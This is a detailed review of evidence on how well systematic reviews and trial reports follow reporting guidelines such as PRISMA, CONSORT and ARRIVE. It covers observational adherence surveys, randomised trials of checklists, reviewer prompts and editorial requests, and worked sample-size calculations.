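Page and Moher (2017), in *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, looked for every study that had evaluated PRISMA or its extensions, and found 100. In 57 of these, researchers had scored systematic reviews against the checklist, usually in a single medical field, for a total of 6,487 reviews. Page and Moher pooled the results for each item and, where a study had separated full from partial reporting, counted only full reporting.

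Among 2,382 of the reviews, all published in 2010 or later, more than 80% reported each of 12 items, including the objectives, eligibility criteria, sources searched and conclusions. Fewer than 67% reported each of nine others. Three of these were the search strategy, the funding, and whether the review had a protocol or registration, which only 21% reported. The other six were the methods and results of three analyses: the risk of bias in each included study, bias across studies (such as unfavourable results that nobody published), and additional analyses such as subgroup comparisons.

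Some of these items were hard to satisfy because they had several parts. To satisfy the risk-of-bias item, for example, authors had to describe how they assessed the risk, whether they assessed it for whole studies or for each outcome, and how they would use the judgements when combining results.

The reviews from 2010 onward reported nearly every item more often than the whole collection did. The whole collection includes those recent reviews, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. The figures for recent reviews also come from only 27 of the 57 studies, whose assessors may have been stricter or more lenient than those in the other studies. Too few studies gave separate results for pre-PRISMA reviews to allow a proper comparison, and authors of some of those reviews could already have used QUOROM.

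Few of the 100 studies could provide evidence on whether PRISMA caused changes in reporting. All were observational, and 86 were cross-sectional. Six compared reporting before and after some change, but without a control group. Eight related adherence to journals' endorsement of PRISMA, but journals choose whether to endorse it. Page and Moher found no controlled study planned in advance to test whether PRISMA works, and were surprised that the standard of evidence was so much lower than for bringing a drug to market.

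### Reviews from 2014 and 2020

Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues (2022) made a more careful comparison over time in *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews*. They randomly sampled 300 reviews with meta-analyses indexed in November 2020, and two people scored each one. They then compared the 294 of these that covered health interventions with 110 similar reviews from February 2014, which an overlapping team had scored on similarly worded questions.

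| What the review reports | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a reporting guideline | 29% | 82% |
| Full search strategy for at least one database | 55% | 72% |
| Total number of records found | 83% | 100% |
| How the authors prepared data for meta-analysis | 15% | 34% |

These were the only clear improvements. More than 90% of reviews already reported five other items in 2014, and the estimates for six more were too uncertain to show whether reporting had changed.

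Of the 300 reviews from 2020, 38% cited a registration record, 62% explained who had assessed the risk of bias, and 22% cited at least one article that the authors had excluded after reading it in full. Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly all the items missing from more than half of the reviews appear only in the explanatory document for PRISMA 2009. Authors who used only the checklist would not have seen them.

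Reviews that cited a guideline were not clearly more complete on any of 27 items than reviews that did not. But only 55 reviews cited no guideline, compared with 245 that did. For an item that half of all reviews report, the difference between groups of these sizes has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit.

Only 20 of the 300 reviews (7%) made any data files, code or similar materials public, including two that shared code. Sharing is easier for a systematic review than for a trial, because the data usually come from published articles and raise fewer patient privacy concerns. The sharing rate was 18% (16 of 87) in journals that required authors to share data or state whether data were available, and 2% (4 of 213) in other journals.

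Some of that difference probably comes from a few unusual journals. Fourteen of the reviews appeared in journals that specialise in systematic reviews, such as Cochrane's, and about eight of these shared materials. If all 14 were in journals with a requirement, excluding them would lower the rate for that group to about 8 of 73 reviews, or 11%, which is still well above 2%. But journals choose their data policies, so the requirement may not explain all of the remaining difference.

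### What changed in 2020

Page and Moher had called for a revision of PRISMA, and both became authors of *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, which came out in March 2021. The new checklist still has 27 numbered items, but several now have sub-items, which brings the total to 42. The item on methods for combining results, for example, became six sub-items. Authors must also now:

- report how they assessed certainty, meaning how much confidence the whole body of evidence deserves, and what they concluded
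- cite studies that seemed to qualify but that they excluded, and explain why
- describe any changes to the registered plan
- declare competing interests
- state which data, code and other materials are public.

The abstract has its own 12-item checklist, which counts as one item on the main list. The companion document *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* breaks the items down further into bullet points.

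The item on searching shows how such changes can lower a review's score even when its reporting is the same. Under the 2009 version, authors had to present the full search strategy for at least one database. The 2020 version asks for the full strategy for every database, register and website searched, along with any filters applied. The stricter wording makes sense because databases index articles under different terms, so readers can't use the strategy for one database to repeat the search in another.

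Of the 300 reviews that Nguyen and colleagues scored, 71% gave a search strategy for at least one database, but only 27% gave one for every database. The same reviews would therefore score 71% on the original PRISMA item and at most 27% on the 2020 item. Because the reviews predate the 2020 version, this drop of at least 44 points comes from the change in the item rather than a change in reporting.

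A longer checklist can also make adherence appear to fall while reviews improve. In an invented example, a revision keeps all 20 items of a checklist and adds ten that authors seldom report. Before the revision, a typical review reports 15 of the original items and one of the ten that are later added. Afterwards, a typical review reports 17 of the original items and three of the new ones. Measured adherence falls from 75% (15 of 20) to 67% (20 of 30), although the typical review now reports more items from both groups.

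| | Score on the 20-item checklist | Score on the 30-item checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Review from before the revision | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Review from after the revision | 17 of 20 (85%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

Reporting improved by 10 points on the old checklist and by 13 on the new one. But if researchers score each review on the checklist in use when it was published, adherence falls from 75% in the earlier reviews to 67% in the later ones.

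Splitting a checklist item into sub-items can raise or lower a review's score. Suppose an item has six parts and a review covers four of them. A strict assessor would give no credit for the whole item, and a lenient one would give full credit. Both would give four out of six if the parts were scored separately.

### Reviews since the revision

The lowest adherence figure comes from *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 222 non-Cochrane reviews of interventions published between January 2022 and February 2023. Of these, 67 (30%) cited the 2020 version of PRISMA, including six that also cited the 2009 version. In total, 39% cited the 2009 version, and 34% did not give a version. The sample included only reviews that mentioned PRISMA, so the share of all reviews that used the 2020 version was presumably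 lower. Some review teams had probably finished most of their work before the 2020 version came out.

Ivaldi and colleagues scored only the 67 reviews that cited PRISMA 2020. None met all 42 items, and the average review met 42.6% of them, with a range of 14% to 76%. The search item was satisfied by 12% of reviews, the item on excluded studies by 10%, and the item on methods for assessing certainty by 7%.

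These scores are low partly because the scoring was strict. A review satisfied an item only if it contained every essential element in the expanded checklist, and it failed any inapplicable item unless its authors said that the item didn't apply. No review satisfied the item on the abstract, so none adhered completely. One likely reason is that this item requires the abstract to name the review's main funder, which hardly any abstracts do. Another team checked 131 reviews in emergency medicine and found none that did.

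*Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* (Suda, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 reviews that used PRISMA 2020 with 100 that did not, published in emergency medicine journals from 2021 to 2023. The reviews that used it reported 72.8% of items, and the others 68.4%. The odds ratio was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). The calculation treats more than 5,000 judgements as independent, although they come from only 131 reviews. A careful team tends to report many items well, so the real uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

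Suda and colleagues found a significant improvement on one of 41 items. Among users, 77% described how they had assessed the risk of bias from missing results, compared with 53% of non-users. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 41 comparisons, on average. But users did better on 30 of the 41 items, though often by very little, and a sample of 31 is too small to detect most differences on single items. The results are equally consistent with a small general advantage and with no advantage.

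Their table also shows a significant difference in the other direction for describing changes to the registered plan (61% of users and 93% of non-users). This difference appears to come from an error in the denominators. The 93% excludes reviews to which the item did not apply, while the 61% seems to include them as failures. Another table in the article implies that all 19 users to whom the item applied satisfied it.

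Scoring still affects the results considerably when everyone uses the same version of PRISMA. On the search item, 52% of the emergency medicine reviews that used PRISMA passed, compared with 12% of the reviews that Ivaldi and colleagues scored. Differences in thoroughness are unlikely to explain all of this fourfold gap.

A larger study of rehabilitation journals, *Association of Use of GRADE, Protocol Registration, and Journal Impact Factor* (Tsuge, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025), found even less difference between reviews that reported using PRISMA 2020 and those that did not. Of the 219 reviews it analysed, all published since 2020, 107 reported using the guideline. These had a median of 28 adequately reported items, compared with 27 for the others. After adjustment for other characteristics, the difference was 0.45 items (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 1.45).

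The adjustment may have removed part of PRISMA's effect, because two of the characteristics, registration and the use of GRADE (a system for rating certainty), correspond to items in PRISMA 2020. Without adjustment the difference was 1.30 items (−0.06 to 2.65), which is still small. Registration and GRADE were associated with higher scores, by 3.4 and 4.3 items, as expected given this overlap. A team that uses GRADE will normally satisfy both items on certainty.

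The newest survey, Cho and Kim's *Reporting quality of systematic reviews published from 2011 to 2024* (2026), scored 20 reviews from a single nursing journal, most of them published before the revision. The reviews reported an average of 23.6 of the 42 sub-items, or 56%. When Cho and Kim combined the sub-items into the 27 main items, scoring some more leniently, the average rose to 64.7%. None of the reviews reported an assessment of certainty in the evidence.

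Some researchers still use the 2009 checklist. *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews underpinning clinical practice guidelines*, whose item numbers match that version, examined reviews behind treatment recommendations for low back pain. It found average adherence of 83.0%, almost twice the figure that Ivaldi and colleagues found. Guideline panels may choose better reviews, but the 2009 checklist is also easier to satisfy, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

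### Citing PRISMA and following it

Most of these comparisons treat a citation of PRISMA as evidence that the authors used it. A citation takes one sentence, and authors may add it because journals expect it or because they copied the flow diagram. Only nine of the 31 users in emergency medicine attached a completed checklist. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20.5% of 200 reviews citing PRISMA 2020 clearly described using it to guide reporting.

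As with CONSORT, authors who don't cite PRISMA may still have learned from it. Comparing reviews that used PRISMA 2020 with reviews that didn't is also partly a comparison of two versions of PRISMA. In emergency medicine, 78 of the 100 reviews that didn't use the 2020 version had used the 2009 one.

Errors of both kinds shrink the observed difference. If following the guideline raises the share of items reported by *E* points, and the authors of a proportion *a* of citing reviews and a proportion *b* of other reviews follow it, then the expected difference between the two groups is:

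observed difference = *E* × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose following the guideline improves reporting by 15 points, and 40% of authors who cite it follow it, compared with 20% of other authors. The observed difference between the groups would be only 3 points, or 15 × (0.4 − 0.2). A study could then find almost no difference even though the guideline worked well for those who followed it.

Selection can have the opposite effect, because careful authors may be more likely both to cite a guideline and to report fully. This may help explain why *Characteristics and completeness of reporting of systematic reviews of prevalence studies* (Buitrago-Garcia, Robles-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) conflicts with the results above. The researchers used the 2009 checklist to score 1,172 reviews from 2010 to 2020, each about how common a disease or other condition is. Naming a guideline was one of the characteristics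 most strongly associated with a higher score. The sample was large enough to detect modest differences, but the researchers also counted guidelines on how to conduct a review, such as Cochrane's handbook, and people who read those may simply be better trained.

Citing a guideline seems to do little by itself. From 2014 to 2020, the share of reviews citing one rose by 53 percentage points, while the share giving a search strategy for at least one database rose by 17 points. For the extra citations to account for that whole gain, reviews that cited a guideline would have to give a strategy about 32 points more often than reviews that did not (17 divided by 0.53). A gap that wide should have been obvious in the 2020 sample, even with only 55 reviews in the smaller group. Something else must have contributed, possibly including PRISMA's influence on authors who never cited it.

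### Before and after March 2021

None of these surveys compares large samples from before and after the revision on the same items. The 2020 reviews that Nguyen and colleagues scored came out a few months before the revision and could serve as a baseline. Plakias, Tsiakiri and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Quality of Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials*, report average scores for reviews of injury prevention in football of 67.3% before the revision and 72.4% after it, but these averages come from only two earlier reviews and three later ones.

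The emergency medicine study by Suda and colleagues comes closest to a useful comparison. They split the 100 reviews that did not use PRISMA 2020 into earlier and later groups at 29 March 2022, a year after the guideline was published. The 66 earlier reviews reported 66.3% of items and the 34 later ones 72.3%. This is not a true before-and-after comparison either, because PRISMA 2020 was available for most of the earlier period.

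Still, the later non-users scored only half a point below the users, who averaged 72.8%. Some of these non-users may have followed the new version without mentioning it, as Suda and colleagues suggest, or reporting may have been improving for other reasons. Either way, the users' 4.4-point advantage may largely reflect timing, because reviews that used PRISMA 2020 could only have appeared after it and were probably more recent on average.

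## Randomised experiments on authors, reviewers and editors

Authors who cite a guideline may be more careful than authors who don't, and journals that require a checklist may differ from other journals in many ways. Researchers can deal with both problems by randomising which manuscripts or authors get a checklist, a reminder or an expert's help, but few have done so. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (Blanco, Altman and colleagues, 2019) identified 31 ways to improve adherence, tried or proposed, from teaching guidelines to graduate students to checking articles at copyediting. Researchers had evaluated 11 of these, and only 4 of the 90 publications on those 11 were randomised trials. At least five more trials have followed.

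Most of the nine trials found no statistically significant benefit. The confidence interval helps to show whether the intervention did little or the trial was too small to tell. For example, if the 95% interval for a gain runs from −2 to 10 percentage points, the data fit a true gain of 15 points poorly but don't rule out a gain of 8.

### Authors

The most convincing improvement came from a writing exercise for students. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (2015), Barnes, Boutron and colleagues gave each of 41 master's and doctoral students the protocol of a real trial and four hours to write the methods section. The section had six parts: trial design, randomisation, blinding, participants, interventions and outcomes. Each student wrote three parts, chosen at random, using COBWEB, an online tool that displays the relevant CONSORT item above the text box, lists the details to report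 and gives an example. They wrote the other three in an empty text box. Because every student wrote with and without the tool, differences in skill between students can't explain the result.

Two assessors, who didn't know when a student had used the tool, looked for details that the researchers had listed in advance for each protocol. The average score was 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7). Scores for trial design rose the most, from 2.7 to 8.1. There was no clear gain for blinding (0.7, −0.7 to 2.0) or outcomes (−0.3, −2.0 to 1.3), though the intervals don't rule one out. Students scored above 6 on both without the tool.

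The published articles on the same trials, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, scored about 5.4, close to what the students scored without the tool. The assessors knew which texts were published, but the result suggests that authors leave out much that they could easily take from their own protocols.

The exercise was a favourable test because the prompts and the scoring both came from CONSORT, and the comparison was with no guidance rather than with the ordinary checklist. Students also got full credit for noting that the protocol lacked a detail. Investigators writing up their own trial may be less willing to point out such a gap.

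Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested a simpler tool on working authors. The 46 participating journals endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Their requests for revisions included a link to a website that randomly assigned authors to one of two groups. One group got a checklist tailored to their type of trial and a program for drawing the flow diagram, while the other got only the program. The checklist had no instructions on how to report each item.

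Assessors scored the revised manuscripts on ten important and often neglected CONSORT items, plus five from each relevant extension. Manuscripts in the checklist group reported 51% of these items, compared with 47% in the other group, a difference of 4 percentage points (−2 to 10). The interval excludes the 15-point gain the trial was designed to detect, but includes gains of up to 10 points.

The analysis covered only 197 of the 324 randomised manuscripts, mainly because many of the others turned out not to report randomised trials. The result was still more precise than the plan implied, although Hopewell and colleagues write that the exclusions made it less precise than planned, and Cobo and González (2016), in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, urge caution in interpreting it for a similar reason. The researchers had assumed a standard deviation of 40 points, which would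 have given a margin of about 9 points either way with the planned 302 manuscripts. The actual standard deviation was 20 points, so the margin was only 6.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a checklist for ARRIVE, the guideline for reporting animal research. They randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015. For half of these, the journal told authors that the manuscript could not go forward until they returned a checklist with a page number for each item. If authors ignored two requests, the manuscript went forward anyway. Most authors returned the checklist, but nobody compared it with the manuscript.

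The journal accepted 340 manuscripts from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. The main outcome was compliance with all 38 sub-items of ARRIVE, and no manuscript in either group achieved it. For the checklist group, this result rules out a true rate of full compliance above about 1%, whereas the researchers had hoped to detect a rate of 10%. But full compliance is a poor measure of smaller improvements, because an article that met 37 sub-items counted as a failure.

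Only one sub-item improved significantly. The share of articles that adequately described animal husbandry, such as housing and feeding, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%, a gain of 22 points (roughly 15 to 29). This information may be among the easiest to add after a study is over. Gains of 5 or 10 points on other sub-items could have gone undetected, because after correction for the number of comparisons, a sub-item reported by half of all articles needed a difference of about 12 points to reach significance.

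In a pilot at *BMJ Open*, authors filled in a checklist when submitting 20 manuscripts and added information to the methods of five. Those five went from reporting 63% of items to 74%. If the other 15 stayed the same, the average gain across all 20 was about 3 points.

The pilot led to a trial of help given earlier in the writing process, *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who had developed the GoodReports website, recruited 130 authors who were starting to write up a study. Half received a Word template that listed the items of the appropriate guideline under the usual article headings, with links to explanations and examples. The control group received general advice on reporting and a recommendation to use the guideline. Both groups were to send in their manuscripts before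 submitting them to a journal, in exchange for a free check by experts.

Even with this incentive, 72% of participants dropped out of the analysis, against an expected 30%. Among the remaining 37 manuscripts, those in the template group completely reported 57% of items and those in the control group 50%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (−4.6 to 18.4). When the researchers counted partly reported items as reported, the figures were 75% and 71%. The main result is compatible with a slight loss, no effect or a gain as large as about 18 points.

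Random assignment is also less likely to keep groups comparable when so many participants drop out. Of the authors who returned manuscripts, 8 of 19 in the control group had published more than ten articles, compared with 2 of 18 in the template group. If experienced authors report their studies more fully, this imbalance could have hidden some of the template's benefit.

### Peer reviewers

Journals could instead ask peer reviewers to look for missing information. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested this at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomised whether the journal also sent those reviewers a reporting guideline with a suggestion to use it and, separately, whether it added a statistician as a third reviewer.

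Two assessors rated 115 manuscripts before and after peer review on 36 aspects of quality, each from 1 to 5. Suggesting a guideline raised the total by 0.9 points. Adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 points, equivalent to raising five or six of the ratings by one point each.

The published 95% intervals are −0.3 to 2.1 for the guideline and 4.3 to 6.7 for the statistician, but both look too narrow. The article gives a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the improvement, which implies a margin of about 2.4 points, twice the published one, and intervals of about −1.5 to 3.3 and 3.1 to 7.9. The statistician's benefit is still clear, but suggesting the guideline could have done nothing or raised at most about three of the 36 ratings by a point. The researchers did not ask whether the reviewers had used the guideline.

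The same journal later tested the two approaches together. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) randomised 92 manuscripts to the usual peer review, either alone or with an extra review by a senior statistician. The statistician compared the manuscript with the relevant guideline, usually STROBE, and asked for whatever was missing. The extra reviews contained an average of 13.5 suggestions.

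Overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, improved by 0.25 points more with the extra review than without it (−0.05 to 0.54). The interval includes the 0.40 points the researchers had hoped for, so the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the review failed. The interval also excludes anything more than a trivial loss of quality. On a secondary measure, 43% of manuscripts improved with the extra review and 20% without it, a difference of 24 percentage points (3 to 44).

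Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers. Many of the statistician's requests came too late to help. For example, the statistician asked about sample size in 92% of manuscripts, but a team that never calculated one can only say so.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled *Medicina Clínica*'s two trials and estimated that reviewers' use of a checklist improved manuscripts by 0.19 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.61). This average doesn't help a journal choose between the two approaches, because it combines 60 manuscripts from the trial that suggested a checklist to clinical reviewers with 92 from the trial of a statistician's review.

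Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, planned a trial of an extra email to reviewers, a much cheaper intervention than using a statistician. The journal would send the email when a reviewer agreed to assess a trial report. It would explain ten important CONSORT items and ask the reviewer to check them and request any missing information from the authors. The researchers designed the trial to detect an increase in the share of the ten items adequately reported, from 56% to 70%.

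The completed trial randomised 510 manuscripts at seven journals, which published 243 of them. Published articles in the email group adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% in the control group, a difference of 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0). A companion trial used ten items from SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols. Among the 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3).

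These are the most precise null results. Both intervals exclude a gain of 14 points, and even a gain of 10 points, or one more item in every ten. Some reviewers may have ignored the email, a risk that Speich and colleagues had noted in advance. But a journal that adopted the same policy would have the same problem, so the trials still show how the policy would work in practice.

### Editors

The remaining trial, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), tested sending authors a list of specific omissions. It randomised 24 trial reports under review at *BMJ Open*, 12 to each group. All the authors had already submitted a CONSORT checklist. For the intervention group, a doctoral student who had spent two years studying adherence to guidelines used the checklist to find where each manuscript covered eight core items.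 He then wrote a report on the omissions, with an example of good reporting for each. For instance, he asked authors to state who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind. The editor sent this report to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

Two assessors scored the revised manuscripts without knowing which had received the extra report. Manuscripts in the intervention group adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group. After adjustment for scores at submission, the difference was 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58). The largest gains were in the descriptions of outcomes, allocation concealment, blinding and the estimated effects of treatment.

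The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group after peer review, so these six had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of them a final score of eight minus its original score, because they considered rejecting a poorly reported trial an editorial success. This is an odd way to measure completeness, since it gives a manuscript that reported two items a final score of six. But the result doesn't depend on this rule. Among the 18 manuscripts that authors revised, the difference was 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75). Six of the nine in the intervention group reached the maximum score, while none in the control group rose to it.

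The researchers also calculated a worst case, which assumed that the rejected manuscripts in the intervention group would not have improved and those in the control group would have reached the maximum. The difference then fell to 0.03 items (−1.45 to 1.63). That scenario is very unlikely, given how little the other control manuscripts improved, but it shows how much six missing results can affect the findings of a trial of 24.

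### Do specific requests work better than general reminders?

The trials measured different things, so the differences in this table are not directly comparable.

| Intervention | Texts analysed | Outcome | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students write with detailed prompts (COBWEB) | 246 parts by 41 students | Score from 0 to 10 | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.7) |
| Authors get a tailored checklist at revision (WebCONSORT) | 197 | Share of selected items reported | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
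| Authors must return an ARRIVE checklist | 672 | Share of articles meeting all 38 sub-items | None in either group |
| Authors get a template before writing (GoodReports) | 37 | Share of items reported | 6.9 points (−4.6 to 18.4) |
| Reviewers get a suggested guideline | 115 | Quality from 36 to 180 | 0.9 (about −1.5 to 3.3, recalculated) |
| A statistician joins the reviewers | 115 | Quality from 36 to 180 | 5.5 (about 3.1 to 7.9, recalculated) |
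| A statistician reviews the manuscript against a guideline | 92 | Quality from 1 to 5 | 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.54) |
| Reviewers get an email on ten CONSORT items | 243 | Share of the ten items reported | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reviewers get an email on ten SPIRIT items | 178 | Share of the ten items reported | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| An editor sends an expert's specific requests | 24 | Items reported out of eight | 1.43 (0.31 to 2.58) |

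General reminders may do little while specific requests from a competent checker work, which would explain much of this pattern. The evidence on reminders is fairly good. Tailored checklists and emails to reviewers produced no clear gain in three trials with 618 analysed manuscripts in total, and the intervals exclude gains of more than about 10 points. The much larger ARRIVE trial also fits, apart from its result for husbandry. A small benefit is still possible, and even two or three points might be worth having, since an email takes almost no effort to send.

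There is much less evidence for specific requests. The gain at *BMJ Open* was 18% of the eight items, with an interval from 4% to 32%. This is about 15 points more than the gain from emailing reviewers about CONSORT, but the interval for that difference, given the uncertainty in both trials, is roughly 0 to 30 points. The trials also used different lists, with only five items in common. At *BMJ Open*, the assessors scored only the eight items covered by the requests, so we don't know whether the rest of the manuscript improved.

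The 2007 trial at *Medicina Clínica* compares the two approaches more directly, because it tested both on the same group of manuscripts. Adding a statistician raised quality by 4.6 points more than suggesting a guideline did (roughly 1.3 to 7.9). This supports the part of the hypothesis about competence. It is weaker evidence about specific requests, because the statisticians gave general reviews rather than working through a list of missing items. An extra reviewer of any kind might also have helped.

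The journal's 2011 trial is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The journal assigned 51 manuscripts to receive specific, guideline-based requests from a senior statistician. That is more than twice the total number of manuscripts in the *BMJ Open* trial, yet the benefit was uncertain. The outcome measure may have been too coarse, since a manuscript could add several missing details without its overall quality rising by a full point on a five-point scale. Authors also had many more requests to deal with, and most were reporting observational studies at a journal that did not ask them to follow a guideline. In the 16 studies of interventions, quality rose by 0.87 points (0.01 to 1.74), but the researchers tested for this difference only after seeing the data.

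Another possibility is that specific guidance can work without a checker. In COBWEB, prompts listed the details students should include, and nobody checked their drafts before they were scored. The GoodReports template was the nearest equivalent for working authors, but that trial lost too many participants to confirm or refute the idea.

Even if the *BMJ Open* result is right, we can't tell from it which part of the intervention mattered. The requests were specific, covered only eight items and came from an expert. They also arrived in a letter from the editor who would decide whether to publish the article, which gave authors a strong reason to comply. With the emails to reviewers, authors learned of an omission only if the reviewer read the email, found the omission and mentioned it.

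A larger trial could separate these explanations. Editors could send every author a letter about the same eight items, randomly choosing whether it explained the items in general or listed what was missing from the manuscript. If both groups improved equally, journals could avoid paying an expert to check manuscripts. The trial would need several checkers and journals, because the result at *BMJ Open* could reflect the skill of one doctoral student.

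### The cost of staffed checking

The student at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. With a gain of 1.43 items per manuscript, that is about an hour of expert time for each additional item reported. Because the gain is uncertain, the true figure could be from about half an hour to nearly five hours.

The journal sent 28 reports of randomised trials for peer review during about five months of recruitment. At that rate, checking eight items in every trial report would take a little under 100 hours a year. Checking the whole CONSORT checklist would take longer, and the journal also publishes many other types of study.

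At *Medicina Clínica*, the statistician took 28 minutes to read a manuscript and 41 minutes to write the review. The journal had 126 manuscripts at this stage in a year, so reviewing them all would take about 145 hours of a senior statistician's time. A large publisher could probably provide this, but many journals depend on part-time editors.

Journals also need people who can apply the guidelines correctly. In the WebCONSORT trial, editorial staff mistakenly enrolled many manuscripts that didn't report randomised trials, and almost a quarter of the authors in the analysis chose the wrong CONSORT extensions or missed one they needed. Experts disagree as well. In the GoodReports trial, two experienced assessors needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to settle their differences, and often had to consult the guideline's explanatory document. An editor can ask for missing information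 without that degree of agreement, but authors will lose patience with requests for details they have already given.

Less senior staff might be able to do some of this checking. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained early-career researchers with a CONSORT-based tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual peer review. It did not test whether authors then improved their manuscripts. Software could also reduce the cost. In 2019, Blanco and colleagues noted that four journals were piloting StatReviewer, a program that checks manuscripts against guidelines. However, none of the nine trials tested automated requests.

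Some of this information may be easiest to request before the study begins, when investigators can still decide to record it. Blanco and colleagues found proposals for funders and ethics committees to require guidelines at that stage, but no study that had evaluated any of them.

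## Information that stays missing: allocation concealment, sample size and harms

Almost every trial report describes the trial's background and who was eligible, but far fewer explain how the investigators concealed the assignments, how they chose the sample size, or how they looked for harms. These omissions may have different causes, so what fixes one may not fix another.

### Allocation concealment

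Two CONSORT 2025 items cover allocation concealment. Authors must describe the mechanism used to assign participants, including any steps to hide the allocation sequence until each assignment. They must also state whether the people who enrolled and assigned participants had access to the sequence. The 2010 version asked who enrolled and who assigned participants, which an author could answer without revealing whether the recruiting doctor could see the sequence.

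The invented sentence "Patients were allocated using a concealed, computer-generated random list" falls short because it describes how the investigators produced the list but not who could see it. An adequate version might read: "The recruiting nurse entered each patient's details on the trials unit's website, which then displayed the assignment. Nobody at the hospital had access to the list." With only the first version, a reader can't judge whether staff could have steered particular patients into one group.

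Some descriptions of allocation concealment are only partly complete. One model sentence reproduced in Hopewell and colleagues' explanation of CONSORT 2025 mentions sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes and little else. It omits whether staff wrote the patient's name on each envelope before opening it, a precaution the same document recommends.

Concealment can also fail if staff can work out the next assignment. Many trials randomise in blocks to keep the groups equal. In a block of four, two patients get the new treatment and two get the control. If staff know the block size and see the first two patients get the new treatment, they know the next two will get the control. CONSORT therefore has a separate item on block size. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion.

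Recent reporting of allocation concealment is still poor. As reported earlier, experts judged the description inadequate in 62% of 150 trials from 2020–2025. Three studies that Hopewell and colleagues cite found an adequate mechanism in 12%, 14% and 27% of trials. A fourth found one in 57%, so the results evidently depend heavily on the choice of journals and the scoring.

### Sample size

Authors must explain how they determined the sample size, "including all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation", a phrase added in 2025. For a trial that compares averages, the assumptions include the primary outcome, the difference the investigators wanted to detect, the standard deviation (how much patients vary), the significance level, the power (the chance of detecting the difference if it exists) and any allowance for dropouts.

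"A power calculation showed that we needed 202 participants" is inadequate, because some combination of assumptions will produce almost any number. One of the model passages in Hopewell and colleagues, from a trial of physical activity, gives enough detail to check. The investigators wanted to detect a difference of 2.1 units on an activity monitor, assumed a standard deviation of 5.3, and chose 80% power and a 5% significance level. The usual approximation for the number of participants per group is:

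*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*σ* / *δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the difference to detect. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. The formula gives 100 participants per group, while the article gives 101. The extra participant comes from a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data.

Recomputing other published calculations shows what a reader can learn from the assumptions:

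- A hip surgery trial assumed a standard deviation of 14 points, but interim data showed 18. The investigators raised the target from 120 patients to 214. The formula gives about 210 for the new target, which is close. With the old standard deviation and the same allowance for dropouts it gives about 128, so the original 120 probably rested on some other assumption that the passage doesn't state.
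- An eye trial expected 55% of patients to improve with standard care and "a 19% increase" to 75% with the added treatment. But 55 plus 19 is 74. The standard formula for proportions gives about 127 patients per group for an improvement to 75% and 142 for one to 74%. The trial planned for 150, so the slip, which may be only rounding, did no harm.
- The GoodReports trial planned for 206 manuscripts. Struthers and colleagues assumed that 20% of control authors and 45% of template authors would write a perfect report, with 90% power and 30% dropout. These assumptions reproduce 206 exactly.

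The GoodReports calculation is correct, but it uses a different outcome from the trial's main one, the average share of items reported. Struthers and colleagues explain that they had no earlier research from which to predict the effect. Given the variation they later observed, the planned 72 manuscripts per group after dropouts could have detected a difference of about 9 or 10 percentage points in that average. Readers can work this out only because the article states its assumptions.

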